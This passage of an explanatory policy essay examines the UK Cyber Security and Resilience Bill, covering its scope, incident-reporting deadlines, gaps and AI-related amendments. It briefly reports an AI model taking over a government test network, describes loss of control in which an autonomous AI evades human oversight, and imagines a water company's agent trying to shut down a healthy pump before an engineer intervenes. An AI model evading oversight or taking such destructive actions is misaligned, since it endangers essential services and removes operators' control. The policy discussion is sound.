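Funding can pay for warnings about flaws, but only a legal duty can make an unwilling system owner act on them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend such duties to more organisations by updating the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which require operators of essential services such as water and energy to manage the risks to their systems. *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), a commentary by the security company NCC Group, lists tougher reporting rules, higher penalties, and new powers for ministers and regulators to set security requirements.

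The Bill would cover large data centres and large load controllers, which are companies that manage the flow of electricity to or from smart appliances. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a record of the Lords debate in July, it would also cover large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' IT. These providers have deep access to their customers' systems, so an attacker who breaks into one may reach hundreds of other organisations.

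Suppose one of them looks after the street-light council's servers and discovers a serious intrusion at 9am on a Monday. It must send the regulator and the NCSC a first notification with basic facts by 9am on Tuesday, and a fuller report by 9am on Thursday. It then has to work out which customers the incident has probably harmed and tell them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that the reporting duty would also cover significant incidents that have not yet disrupted a service.

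The council might therefore wait three days or more for the warning the law guarantees, unless the provider chooses to send one earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's test network. The reports would help the NCSC see a national pattern and warn others, but would often come too late for the first victims.

The duty to report also begins with an incident. A flaw that nobody has exploited probably wouldn't count, so the reports won't give the NERV Centre a list of unrepaired systems. If a water company ignored the centre's warnings, regulators could act against it under the general duty to manage risk, but only if the centre told them. Companies might then be less willing to let the centre look inside their networks, so the government will have to decide whether to enforce the warnings at the risk of less cooperation.

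The Bill would not cover many of the owners in these cases. The Lords committee called its scope "limited", and it leaves out the food industry and most of the public sector, including the street-light council. It also places no duties on the street-light company or PHP's maintainers as software developers. Townsend (2026) reported in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* that a late change would let ministers restrict technology providers they consider risky. That could keep a hostile supplier out of a power station, but it would do little about an ordinary supplier that writes careless code.

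The Bill is close to becoming law. The UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), shows that ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons completed its first consideration on 16 June 2026. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

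It will take longer to have an effect. Martin reported that nobody expects enforcement before 2028. Horne's two years end in November 2028, so the first attacks he predicted could come before regulators can punish anyone for poor defences. Companies may prepare earlier because they know enforcement is coming, but they are unlikely to start with old systems that have no funded replacement.

Ministers are also considering how the law should deal with AI. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said the government would consider strengthening the Bill and the rules around it to protect essential services from loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight. It would also look at how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent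 repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details will follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. The same package would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The near-miss rules could matter for the Cyber Shield if its agents one day repair live systems on their own. Suppose a water company's agent tries to shut down a healthy pump and an engineer stops it in time. No customer loses water and no attacker is involved, so the company might see no reason to report it. If it had to report it, other companies using the same agent could check theirs before the same mistake happened elsewhere and nobody stopped it in time. The consultation will have to decide how serious a near miss must be to require a report,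 since an agent that makes thousands of changes a day could produce more reports than anyone can read.
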